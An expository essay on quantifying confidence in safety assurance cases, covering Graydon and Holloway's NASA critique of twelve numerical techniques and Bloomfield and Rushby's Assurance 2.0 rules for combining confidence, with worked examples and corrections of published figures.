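# John Rushby on putting a number on confidence in assurance cases, and the debate about it

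## Assurance cases and the 2016 critique of numerical confidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough to use. When it concerns safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The developer of the system, which might be a railway signal or an insulin pump, writes the case. An assessor, who may be a regulator, a customer or an independent reviewer, reads it and decides whether the system can go into service.

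The practice took shape in Britain. In the 1970s a national committee on safety at work found that people followed detailed safety rules without thinking, and that the rules were often out of date before or soon after they took effect. Britain responded by making operators assess their own risks, choose their own controls and defend those choices. The approach later spread to offshore oil and gas, railways, defence, cars and some medical devices, according to Graydon and Holloway's 2016 memorandum from NASA's Langley Research Center, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*.

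John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California. Robin Bloomfield is at City St George's, University of London, and has worked at Adelard, the firm that developed one of the two common notations for drawing assurance cases. Rushby and Bloomfield accept a probability as a measure of confidence in an assurance case, but only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who wrote the NASA memorandum, doubt that anyone has shown such numbers to be trustworthy.

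### A small example, and why anyone wants a number

Suppose a developer's top claim is that a system is safe. The developer supports it with two subclaims, that the design eliminates hazard A and that it eliminates hazard B. Each subclaim rests on evidence, such as test results, a mathematical proof about the software, or a fault tree analysis, which traces how individual failures could combine into an accident.

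The step from the two subclaims to the top claim works only if A and B are the only hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call a condition of this kind a sideclaim. They grant that a developer could write it as an ordinary premise, but they keep it separate because such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) use the same argument structure but leave the condition unstated in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, a report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Rushby (2017), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance*, explains that eliminating A and B merely suggests that the system is safe unless the sideclaim is included, in which case safety follows logically. The remaining doubt is then about the sideclaim, which a reviewer can assess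 by examining the record of how engineers searched for hazards.

Some doubt about a claim always remains, because tests cover only a sample of conditions and a hazard search can miss hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby use "confidence" in a claim to mean an assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true. Doubt is one minus that probability.

An assessor has to decide how much confidence is enough, and a number seems like it would help. In a 2011 paper quoted by Goodenough and colleagues, Alan Wassyng and others called for an "objective, repeatable assessment" of confidence in a system's safety. They described this as arguably the most important problem for future work on safety cases.

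A second motive comes from graduated assurance, the practice of requiring less evidence or rigour for parts of a system that pose less risk. Assurance is expensive, and most standards allow this saving. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, Level A. Rushby lists 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. The number requiring independent verification falls from 33 at Level A to 21, 8 and 5. Rushby reasons that if a Level A case is compelling and valid, a Level D case must be less so, and somebody ought to be able to say how much confidence is lost. Counting objectives is not enough to work this out, because Level D drops an entire layer of detailed software requirements and every argument step that depended on it, so the argument changes structure as well as losing evidence.

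### Graydon and Holloway's twelve techniques

By 2015 researchers had been proposing ways to calculate confidence for about two decades, and vendors were selling tools to do it. Graydon and Holloway collected twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Most of the techniques were proposed to help people decide whether a system is safe or secure enough to deploy.

Five of the techniques use Bayesian belief networks. The analyst draws a graph in which each node is an uncertain variable, such as whether a proof is correct, and the arrows mark dependencies. The analyst supplies probabilities for the outermost nodes and rules for combining them, and software calculates the probability of the node that stands for safety. Six techniques use Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, which represent belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, so an analyst can distinguish having no evidence about a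 hazard from having evidence that the hazard persists. The last technique rates each item on a five-point scale and takes weighted averages.

Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each paper's worked example, then altered it to look for a result that no sensible engineer would accept. Wherever possible, they kept the original weights, input values and combination rules so that a proponent could not easily dismiss the result as a misuse of the technique. They reasoned that one implausible result is enough to cast doubt on a technique, and that a single plausible example cannot show it works in general.

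They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. The papers on two others contained no worked example that they could replicate. They replicated the calculation for the last one but judged the example an unsuitable basis for a variant. Rushby wrote in his 2017 slides, and again with Bloomfield in their 2025 report, that all the methods examined can give implausible results. The memorandum supports that statement for nine methods and leaves the other three untested.

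### Good evidence that hides bad

The most common fault, which Graydon and Holloway found in six techniques, was that strong evidence about one matter hid missing or contrary evidence about another. Their main illustration uses a Dempster–Shafer technique by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee. The analyst gives each item of evidence values for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, which add up to one. Two items that independently support the same claim reinforce each other. In the worked example, a fault tree analysis with sufficiency 0.70 and a set of tests with sufficiency 0.50 give a combined sufficiency of 0.815. When a claim covers several hazards, the technique takes a weighted average over them, and the example weights them equally.

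Graydon and Holloway extended the example to 21 hazards. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design, shows that the first 20 have been eliminated, with a sufficiency of 0.800 for each. The fault tree and the tests cover the last one. The claim that the developers have dealt with all the hazards then scores 0.801.

Next they supposed that somebody had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so that the proof does not show what it was meant to show. Sufficiency for that hazard falls to 0.050 and insufficiency rises to 0.900. The new average is

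(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765.

A worthless proof about one hazard lowers the result by less than 0.04. In another variant, the operating history shows hazard 21 occurring far more often than the safety limit allows, and the result is 0.777. Ayoub and colleagues had no explicit rule for accepting an argument, but they rejected one of their own because its uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. Uncertainty is only 0.096 in both variants, so both pass by that standard.

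Graydon and Holloway wrote that the fault is not necessarily fatal. They worried that an analyst might use the high total to justify not investigating the bad proof or the bad operating record, when accepted safety practice is to find the cause of any such result before deciding to overlook it. Bloomfield and Rushby later replied that such a case should fail a logical check before any calculation.

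### Redrawing the list of hazards

The number of hazards in a system depends partly on the analyst, who can often split one dangerous state into two or combine two into one. Graydon and Holloway argued that such choices should have little effect on confidence if the system, its controls and the evidence stay the same, but in three techniques the effect was large.

They returned to the example with the worthless proof and redefined hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard. This reduced sufficiency from the published 0.765 to 0.079, raised uncertainty to 0.868, and changed the argument from acceptable to unacceptable.

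The figure of 0.079 looks like an arithmetic slip. After the merger three hazards remain, with sufficiencies of 0.800, 0.050 and 0.815, which add up to 1.665. The technique's formula requires dividing this sum by three, which gives 0.555, whereas 0.079 is the result of dividing it by the old total of 21.

| Variant of the example | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, all evidence in order | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
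| Proof for hazard 20 worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating history contradicts the claim about hazard 21 | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| Proof for hazard 20 worthless, hazards 1–19 merged (as published) | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |
| The same variant, dividing by three | 0.555 | 0.370 | 0.075 |

The correction weakens the example but doesn't remove its point. Relabelling the hazards still lowers sufficiency by 0.21, far more than discovering the worthless proof did. But uncertainty is now low, so the argument would still pass the rough test that Ayoub and colleagues applied, and the reported switch from acceptance to rejection no longer occurs.

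Yamamoto's weighted-average technique provides a clearer example. It scores claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). A system with one poorly controlled hazard scores 1.85. Merging hazards 1 to 9 lowers the score to 1.25 and changes the verdict from "strongly satisfied" to "satisfied", although the system has not changed.

Graydon and Holloway anticipated the objection that the equal weights were to blame, since hazards differ in likelihood and severity. They pointed out that the papers used equal weights in every example of an argument over hazards that included weights, and gave no other guidance on choosing them.

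### Doubting the hazard list

The third counterexample concerns the sideclaim in the small example above. Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng had built a Bayesian belief network for an argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. One node represents how completely the analysts identified the hazards. With 85% confidence in completeness, the network gives 89.460% confidence that the system is safe.

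Graydon and Holloway changed only that node. Confidence in safety is 89.996% when confidence in completeness is 99.9%, and 86.404% when it is 0.1%. An assessor who is almost certain that the hazard list is incomplete would still be about 86% confident that the system is safe, which Graydon and Holloway rightly call implausible.

The cause is the table that links completeness to the rest of the network. In that table, an incomplete hazard list matters only when information about the missing hazards is obtainable, and even then the premises have an 80% probability of being adequate. Since the example also assigns 90% to the elimination of A and B, the result can never fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, however bad the hazard search was. Zhao and colleagues had described the table's values as very arbitrary and wanted experts and stakeholders to discuss them in practice. The example is therefore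 evidence against their particular numbers more than against Bayesian networks in general. It also shows how easily readers can miss a critical assumption in a calculation when the result looks reasonable.

### Errors in the other direction

Averaging tends to give too much confidence, whereas multiplying can give too little. Graydon and Holloway found the second problem in a technique by Cyra and Górski, which multiplies belief in the premises together for some kinds of argument step. They imagined a system with twenty hazards. The assessor is certain that the developers have adequately controlled four of them, has very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about the other three. The technique returns *very low* confidence that the system is safe. It returns the same grade when the assessor is certain about nineteen hazards and has almost no support for the claim that the twentieth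 is controlled. Any threshold strict enough to reject the second system would also reject the first, and the effect grows with the number of hazards.

Other problems were specific to a single technique. The SERENE project's manual included a network that treats the frequency and severity of failures as separate variables before combining them. Graydon and Holloway described two systems with the same sets of frequencies and severities. The worst failure is among the rarest in the good system but the most frequent in the bad one. The network produces the same result for both, although their risks differ by a factor of at least a hundred thousand.

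A technique by Nair and colleagues scores a hazard log, the record of identified hazards, on criteria such as whether a second person verified it and whether information exists on the staff's competence. A log could therefore score very high even if the engineers who wrote and verified it had a long, well-documented history of incompetence.

### The evidence that the techniques work

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence supporting the techniques. Several papers appealed to the soundness of Bayesian or Dempster–Shafer mathematics, but sound mathematics does not make up for a poor model of the argument or poor inputs. Graydon and Holloway knew of only two empirical studies.

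Cyra and Górski ran an experiment with 31 master's students in information technology. They split the students into three groups, one for each kind of argument step. Each student judged how strongly the premises of five simple arguments supported their conclusions, and repeated some of these judgements. The students' repeated judgements differed from their first ones by a root-mean-square average of 0.62 to 1.03 categories on the technique's verbal scales. The technique's results differed from the students' judgements by 0.66 to 1.10 categories.

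The gap between the formula's results and the students' judgements was thus about as large as the inconsistency within each student's own judgements. Graydon and Holloway called the results encouraging but had two main reservations. Cyra and Górski had used the same data to tune and test the formulas, and they mentioned no safeguard such as cross-validation, in which researchers test on data held back from the tuning. Also, a few students judging a few simple arguments may not represent experienced assessors judging real ones. A harder problem is that the experiment measured agreement with human judgement, and people may generally misjudge such arguments.

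The other study was a survey in which Nair and colleagues gave 21 safety experts a presentation on their technique and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of safety evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway gave this little weight. Respondents sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, and the papers contained no mention of a precaution against that. More importantly, nobody had data on how accurate the technique was, so the experts had no basis for judging its accuracy.

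The memorandum also raises practical objections. Most of the input probabilities have no trustworthy source, and the papers that relied on expert judgement instead did not show that it was good enough. The work is also considerable. Zhao and colleagues' technique requires twelve nodes, nine input probabilities and a conditional probability table for each reasoning step, and a full assurance case might contain thousands of steps and citations of evidence.

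### What would count as proof

Graydon and Holloway set out what proponents of numerical confidence would have to show, but did not conclude that it is worthless. First, a technique should be repeatable, so that different people who apply it to the same argument get similar results. This is necessary but far from sufficient, since a technique that always reported "medium confidence" would pass. Second, the results should stay roughly the same across different but acceptable arguments for the same system, because two competent engineers will never write identical cases. Finally, systems that score higher should have fewer accidents and incidents. That would be the most telling test and the hardest to run, because accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety arguments confidential.

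They also wanted a stated decision rule. If a technique yields 80% confidence, an assessor needs to know whether that is too little to deploy the system, barely enough or ample. Few of the papers said precisely how to use the result. Without a rule, users cannot interpret the number, and other researchers cannot tell whether the technique has succeeded.

Graydon and Holloway's case depends on placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes a technique. A proponent might answer that the counterexamples are rare and that the technique does well on average. They accept that this could be true, but say that only studies of typical analysts working on typical arguments could establish it. A proponent might also argue that assessors must judge confidence somehow and have nothing better. They reply that a number no more reliable than a verbal judgement may do more harm, because its apparent precision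 invites trust. Nor are they persuaded by the argument that calculation is systematic, since a systematic procedure can produce consistent errors.

Graydon and Holloway's objection is fairly narrow. They object to relying on these numbers when deciding whether a critical system should enter or remain in service. They say they have not shown the underlying probability theories to be wrong, and they allow that the techniques might have some value. Their counterexamples also don't show how often the techniques mislead people in practice. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) still found that little was known about how people use methods for assessing confidence.

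The Software Engineering Institute had already proposed a scheme, set out by Goodenough and colleagues, in which reviewers list the specific doubts about a claim, known as defeaters, and report how many they have eliminated. A score of 3/4 means that they have eliminated three doubts and one remains; it is not a probability in the usual sense. The score depends on how the writer divides up the argument, so the same test of a small program can earn 3/4 or 1/2. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, objected that L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who formalised the scale, had intended it as a ranking, on which arithmetic has no meaning.

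## Bloomfield and Rushby's position to 2024: soundness first, then probability

Rushby was working on the problem before the NASA memorandum came out. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), he considered three ways of weakening an argument for a less critical system. The first is to drop a subclaim, which Rushby advised against because the step that relied on it no longer holds. The second is to restructure the argument, as DO-178C does at Level D. The third is to keep every claim but accept weaker evidence for some of them. The argument then remains sound but loses strength, and Rushby hoped to measure this loss.

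By January 2017 Rushby had read the results of Graydon and Holloway's NASA study, and in a talk that month he asked of methods for calculating confidence, "Don't you need a semantics first?" By semantics he meant an account of what an argument means. His own account separates evidential steps from reasoning steps. An evidential step runs from observations, such as test results, to a claim about the system, and the assessor weighs all the evidence for that claim together. A reasoning step runs from claims to a further claim, and the assessor judges it by logic. Once the evidence for a claim passes some threshold of credibility, the claim can serve as a premise for the reasoning steps above it. The assessor establishes that the whole argument is sound in this sense before measuring its strength. Rushby thought the techniques in the NASA study had gone wrong because they treated a case as a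 collection of evidence and left out the logic connecting it.

### Why reasoning steps should be deductive

This separation became the basis of Assurance 2.0. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) wanted reasoning steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". The subclaims and the sideclaim together guarantee the parent claim in a deductive step, but only suggest it in an inductive step. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that an inductive step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw.

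Rushby also argued in 2015 that an inductive step must be nearly deductive to be any good, so adding some missing assumption would make it deductive. A developer who knew anything about that assumption would be irresponsible to leave it out. The developer must therefore know nothing about it, and cannot estimate how much doubt the gap creates.

This is slightly overstated. An engineer who cannot name a missed hazard may still know how often similar searches have missed one. The formulas that Bloomfield and Rushby later proposed require a numerical estimate of this sort for the sideclaim that the hazard list is complete. The better reason for writing a sideclaim is that it gives reviewers a definite statement to challenge.

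Arguments about the real world don't look deductive, and some philosophers have doubted whether even scientific laws can support deductive reasoning. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but not if something rigid encases part of it, or if someone is hammering one end flat, and nobody can complete the list of exceptions. Carl Hempel thought this was a real difficulty, though other philosophers disagreed. If he was right, an honest engineer would label every reasoning step inductive. Rushby replied that the label has no practical benefit, because it gives no information about how important the unknown exceptions are. An engineer who calls the step deductive asserts that the listed conditions are the only ones that matter. Rushby admitted that this is hubris philosophically, but it invites reviewers to find another condition.

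Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach Natural Language Deductivism, a term that the philosopher Trudy Govier introduced as a pejorative for treating informal arguments as proofs. Each step of the argument should be deductive, but the premises need only be reasonable or plausible, so the conclusion is only reasonable or plausible too. If developers cannot make a step deductive, they can add an unsupported sideclaim reading "something missing here" as a reminder. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend labelling any case that still contains such gaps "inductive" and examining it with particular scepticism.

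### Raising and resolving doubts

A deductive argument can still have false premises. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for accepting premises is indefeasibility, an idea from epistemology. Rushby introduced it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that shows two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she would abandon that reason if she learned that the clock had stopped. She should have considered whether it was working. A case is indefeasible when people have looked for such possibilities so thoroughly that they are confident no credible new information would change the decision.

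A reviewer who doubts part of the argument attaches a defeater to it, such as the objection that the justification for a step is inadequate. The affected claim and the claims above that depend on it then count as unsupported until somebody resolves the defeater. If the defeater is right, the developers must change the argument and possibly the system. If it is wrong, they record why and can keep the exchange for later reviewers. They may also accept it as a residual doubt if they can show that the risk is small enough. Small doubts can add up, however. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that if an automated checker cannot settle some questions about a program and leaves them to human reviewers, ten such questions might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

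### Weighing the evidence

Probability comes in before anyone calculates confidence in the whole case, because the assessor must decide whether the evidence is good enough for its claim to serve as a premise. A natural measure is P(C|E), the probability of claim C given evidence E. But P(C|E) may be high only because the assessor already believed C. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore turn to confirmation measures, which express how much the evidence adds. The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed

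log P(C|E) / P(C).

This is zero when the evidence makes no difference, positive when it supports the claim and negative when it counts against it. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an expert is neutral about a claim (0.5) and becomes confident (0.9) after seeing the evidence. The ratio is 1.8, and its base-ten logarithm is 0.26. They call this "rather lukewarm", but the score is low partly because of the scale. For a claim that starts at 0.5, even conclusive evidence would score only log 2, or 0.30.

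They suggest probing further with a measure that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War:

log P(E|C) / P(E|¬C).

¬C means the claim is false, so the assessor has to estimate how likely the same evidence would be in that case. The measure also equals the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on C. In the example, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, which gives log 9, or 0.95. If the expert had become very confident (0.99), Keynes' measure would have risen only from 0.26 to 0.30, whereas Good's would have risen from 0.95 to 2.00.

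The assessor should consider the opposite claim because evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has no weight. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether a test has passed. Suppose the evidence that an oracle is sound is that it performed well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, an oracle that misjudges the new ones could have performed just as well on the old version.

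Similar reasoning favours varied evidence. After a first item of evidence E1, a second item E2 multiplies the probability of the claim by

P(E2|C and E1) / P(E2|E1).

The factor is largest when E2 would be surprising given E1 alone but expected if the claim is also true. After a long run of successful tests, further successes are no surprise, so the developer may gain more from a different method, such as static analysis, which examines a program without running it.

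Assessors can do this weighing informally, with grades such as low, medium and high. Sceptics may still doubt that people handle probabilities well enough. In an experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a philosophy graduate with a history of political activism. Most people thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be right. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a later interpretation, that people were judging how well the description supported each statement. That would make people good at weighing evidence. It would also be a problem for calculations of confidence, which need estimates of P(C|E), because people asked for a probability may be reporting something else.

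### Numbers inside and outside the argument

Soundness is a yes-or-no verdict, but probabilities can enter an assessment in two ways. In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim. The top claim might be that the system fails on fewer than one demand in a million, and the argument has to establish this from evidence and an accepted theory of reliability. In an external assessment, the assessor assigns a probability to a claim that is simply true or false, such as "the system has no critical faults". Being 99.9% confident that a system has no critical faults is different from claiming that it is 99.9% reliable.

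When a decision requires a number, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the internal kind, because the argument must then justify the number explicitly and reviewers can challenge it like any other claim. An example in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper starts by supporting a reliability figure with the claim that the system passed N tests. But almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored, so the developers must claim N successes in a row and no other failures. They also need a sideclaim, with its own evidence, that the theory of statistical testing is valid and that they applied it correctly.

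An external assessment uses general rules that ignore the kind of system, so its results are much more approximate. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for comparing arguments, or parts of the same argument, and for deciding where to direct effort.

### The product and the sum of doubts

Up to 2024 they offered two rules for external assessment. Under both, the assessor gives a numerical P(C|E) for each claim that rests on evidence and a probability for each assumption, then works upwards. The product rule multiplies confidence in the sideclaim W by confidence in each of the subclaims S1 to Sn:

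confidence in C = P(W) × P(S1) × … × P(Sn).

If the subclaims are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that all of them are true. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that multiplication can also work without independence. Reviewers have already accepted every claim in a sound case, so an assessor who judges one claim implicitly takes the others as true. The number for each subclaim is then a conditional probability, and conditional probabilities can be multiplied. They concede that some may find this assumption too aggressive.

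The second rule adds up the doubts:

doubt about C ≤ doubt about W + doubt about S1 + … + doubt about Sn.

This does not require the claims to be independent. The probability that at least one of them is false is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being false. It equals that sum only if no two of them can be false together.

Suppose an assessor has confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in three subclaims and is certain of the sideclaim. The product is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612. The doubts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, which add up to 0.45 and leave a confidence of 0.55. If confidence in the sideclaim is 0.9, the two results fall to 0.551 and 0.45.

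In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby supposed that any good estimate would lie between the two results, but one of their own examples casts doubt on this. To argue that a computer keeps its tasks apart, a developer might show that it separates them in time and in space. Both subclaims may depend on the same operating system kernel, so they are likely to be both true or both false. This dependence makes the probability that all the subclaims are true higher than the product of their separate probabilities. In the example with three subclaims, the probability that all are true could be as high as 0.8, the confidence in the weakest one. The parent claim may be more probable still, since a system can be safe even if one of the reasons for thinking so is wrong.

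### Why the results shrink

Each additional claim that carries any doubt lowers the result. In his 2015 report Rushby calculated that ten claims at 0.99 give about 0.9, whether one multiplies the probabilities or adds the doubts. A hundred such claims give 0.37 by multiplication and zero by adding doubts. He called both calculations "too crude and pessimistic" to assess confidence in a top claim.

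Bloomfield and Rushby later worked through an argument with several levels. Each step has three subclaims and a sideclaim, and confidence in every item at the bottom is 0.99.

| Levels of reasoning | Items at the bottom | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.07 | 0 |

The number of levels matters only because it increases the number of items. Unless an assessor adjusts the figures by hand, confidence in the top claim is the product of all the confidences at the bottom, regardless of the argument in between. Deleting a branch and its evidence therefore raises confidence in the top claim.

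Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out these results themselves and called them counterintuitive. They replied that deleting a branch leaves the step above it no longer deductive, unless the branch was redundant. The developers must then repair the argument, and the remaining evidence may have to support different claims, with different confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow an assessor to override the calculated value. For instance, the detailed requirements at the higher levels of DO-178C add claims and so lower the calculated result, although an assessor may trust two small steps far more than one large one. The override deals with this but makes the result depend on personal judgement at more points. Graydon and Holloway had asked for evidence that different people would get similar results.

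The advice in 2024 was that absolute values "carry little significance". Bloomfield and Rushby had already explained that the inputs are human judgements, which may vary greatly between assessors and circumstances, and that the rules probably underestimate confidence. Modern aircraft have an excellent safety record even though such calculations would give rather low confidence in them. One reason is that aircraft control systems have a lot of redundancy and repeat their calculations many times a second, so they often correct the effects of small faults. Bloomfield and Rushby use a statistical method to predict long-run safety from confidence in a case. The method needs a starting confidence above 0.9, and they accepted that this might be hard to reach with their formulas. They expected the final decision to be a human judgement about the case as a whole.

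That leaves comparison as the main use, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites the value of comparative judgements as a reason for trying Assurance 2.0 on an AI system. Comparisons also need care. Rushby showed in 2015 that if ten claims each start at 0.99, reducing one to 0.5 lowers their product to 0.46, whereas reducing all ten to 0.95 lowers it only to 0.6. He suggested that graduated assurance might relax all the evidence a little instead of some of it a lot. But reducing the one claim to 0.5 adds more doubt in total, 0.49 against 0.40. If that claim falls only to 0.59, the doubts sum to 0.5 in both cases, and the product is 0.54 instead of 0.46.

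### The diagnosis of the NASA results

In 2022 and again in 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested that the techniques in the NASA study had failed because they attempted "a double duty", using a single calculation both to test whether the argument was sound and to measure how strong it was. They consider probability poorly suited to testing soundness, which is a matter of logic. An assessor using Assurance 2.0 would reject a subclaim in the case with the worthless proof for hazard 20, and the sideclaim in the case where the hazard list was almost certainly incomplete, so no calculation would be made for either case.

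The diagnosis accounts well for the counterexamples in which good evidence masked bad evidence, but less well for some of the others. An argument about twenty hazards can be sound, with 0.95 confidence that each is controlled, yet the product is 0.36. Graydon and Holloway found the same fault in Cyra and Górski's technique. Regrouping the hazards can still change the result too. Twenty hazards at 0.99 give 0.82, but if the analyst merges nineteen of them and assigns 0.99 to the merged claim, the product is 0.98. The merged claim probably deserves a lower figure, but the product rule doesn't require one.

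Bloomfield and Rushby offered the diagnosis only as a suspicion, and said they intended to explore Graydon and Holloway's examples once their software was fully developed. In August 2025 they added a note to the 2024 paper saying they no longer recommended the two formulas for general use, because they had developed more precise methods that take into account why the subclaims support their parent claim.

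## The method of December 2025 and its reply to the critique

The new method appeared in the report dated 29 December 2025, and Bloomfield and Rushby posted a revision in March 2026. For general use, it replaces the product and the sum of doubts, which gave very low confidence in the top claim almost regardless of the argument's structure.

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that, in retrospect, logic and probability serve different purposes. Logically, the parent claim follows at every step if all the subclaims are true. But developers divide claims for different reasons. Two subclaims may support the same conclusion by different methods, in which case the second ought to raise confidence, or each may deal with a different hazard. The old rules lowered confidence in both cases. Under the new method, reviewers still judge soundness first, but the assessor then chooses a formula that fits the reason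 for the division.

### Confidence as the share of concerns eliminated

The assessor considers every scenario consistent with what the case says about the system and its setting, and gives each a subjective probability. A concern is a scenario in which the parent claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the concerns as a rectangle, with each subclaim covering the part it eliminates. Confidence in the parent claim is the share of the rectangle that the subclaims cover together, so it depends on how much they overlap.

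The calculation starts with the evidence. Suppose engineers test some software and measure how much of its structure the tests exercised. The measurement supports a claim that the tests reached the required coverage, but the case needs a more useful claim, such as that the software has no unreachable code. Unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines, is a hazard because a fault might activate it. The assessor estimates the probability of the useful claim given the measured one, then multiplies it by confidence in the sideclaim, which here might be that the engineers measured coverage on the executable code rather than the source code.

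A step with one subclaim works similarly, with an optional factor for the strength of the inference. If confidence is 0.8 in the subclaim and 0.9 in the sideclaim, and the inference has a strength of 0.95, confidence in the parent claim is their product, 0.684. The assessor can either ignore a residual doubt as negligible or estimate the probability that it will have no impact and propagate that probability up the argument.

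### Choosing a rule

A step with several subclaims needs a rule for combining them. Suppose developers use both testing and static analysis to show that there is no unreachable code. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is the product of the separate doubts.

A different rule applies when a claim is divided by hazard, component or operating condition, because each subclaim covers its own part of the rectangle. The assessor averages the confidence in the parts, weighting each by its share of the risk. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, hazard 1 alone carries 60% of the risk, hazard 2 alone 30%, and everything else, including both together, 10%. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts gives an overall confidence of 90.5%.

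If one subclaim covers everything that the others cover, the assessor uses only the largest figure. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments, but the rule gives a cautious estimate when developers cannot show that diverse methods are independent. Finally, each subclaim may depend on the success of the one before it, in which case the assessor multiplies conditional probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* supplied the example of developers who must detect an attack, revise the safety case and withdraw the system.

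The table applies the rules to subclaims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and includes the two old rules for comparison.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse and independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |
| One contains the others | largest value | 0.9 |
| Partitions weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | weighted average | 0.865 |
| Equal partitions | average | 0.85 |
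| Each conditional on the last | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |

The assessor multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim, for instance that the partitions are complete and don't overlap.

The same three inputs give anything from 0.55 to 0.997 depending on the rule, so the remaining doubt varies by a factor of 150. These results are consistent because the inputs mean different things under different rules. In a partition, for example, 0.9 refers only to that part of the concerns. But the choice of rule can matter much more than the assessors' estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two subclaims at 49%, which yield 74% if they are independent but could yield anything from 49% to 98% if they are not. They suggest trying the alternatives when the relationship is unclear and investigating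 further if the difference is significant.

The new rules fix the shrinkage. In the earlier four-level argument, where every item at the bottom had confidence of 0.99, the product fell to 0.07. Bloomfield and Rushby don't rework that example, but treating every step as equal partitions would give 0.85, and treating every step as diverse would give 0.99. Deleting a diverse subclaim now lowers confidence, as it should. Deleting the weakest of three equal partitions still raises confidence, from 0.85 to 0.875, unless the assessor also lowers the confidence assigned to the sideclaim that the partitions are complete.

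The diversity rule also fails to account for how confident the assessor was beforehand. Suppose testing alone would leave an assessor 95% confident and static analysis alone 90% confident. The rule gives a combined confidence of 99.5%. If the assessor started at 50%, Bayes' theorem gives nearly the same answer, 99.4%, provided the two results are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. But if the assessor started at 90%, the static analysis has added nothing and the answer should be 95%. The confirmation measures that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for weighing evidence would show that the analysis added nothing, but the formula doesn't include them.

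### Bayesian networks, and why not Dempster–Shafer

When subclaims depend on each other in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian belief network for that step, instead of or alongside the ordinary calculation. They illustrate this with an argument that software is correct because it passed its tests. Confidence is 99% in the specification, 92% in the test oracle and 97% in the test results, and the average is 96%. But the engineers derive both the software and the oracle from the specification, and the test results depend on the software and the oracle. A network of these links, with its own invented probabilities, gives 99.49% confidence in software that has passed.

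An assessor can also use the network to calculate how likely incorrect software is to pass its tests. The chance is 33.07%, partly because the oracle is poor. When Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that testing may not start until the specification is shown to be testable, the chance falls to 13.33%. This suggests improving the argument by replacing the bare assumption that the oracle is correct with reviews of the oracle and evidence about testability.

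These outputs do not follow from the inputs in the report. Recalculating from the stated probabilities gives an incorrect system a 13.7% chance of passing, which falls to 7.6% with the testability requirement, and gives 99.79% confidence after a pass. The published figures come out exactly if an incorrect system with a bad oracle passes 85.7% of the time, but the report's table has 30%. Somebody probably entered that value wrongly in the software. Bloomfield and Rushby say they chose the probabilities arbitrarily and care more about the relationships, and the oracle is still a weak point after the correction. But the error is hard to see without redoing the calculation, which is a drawback of using networks to check anything.

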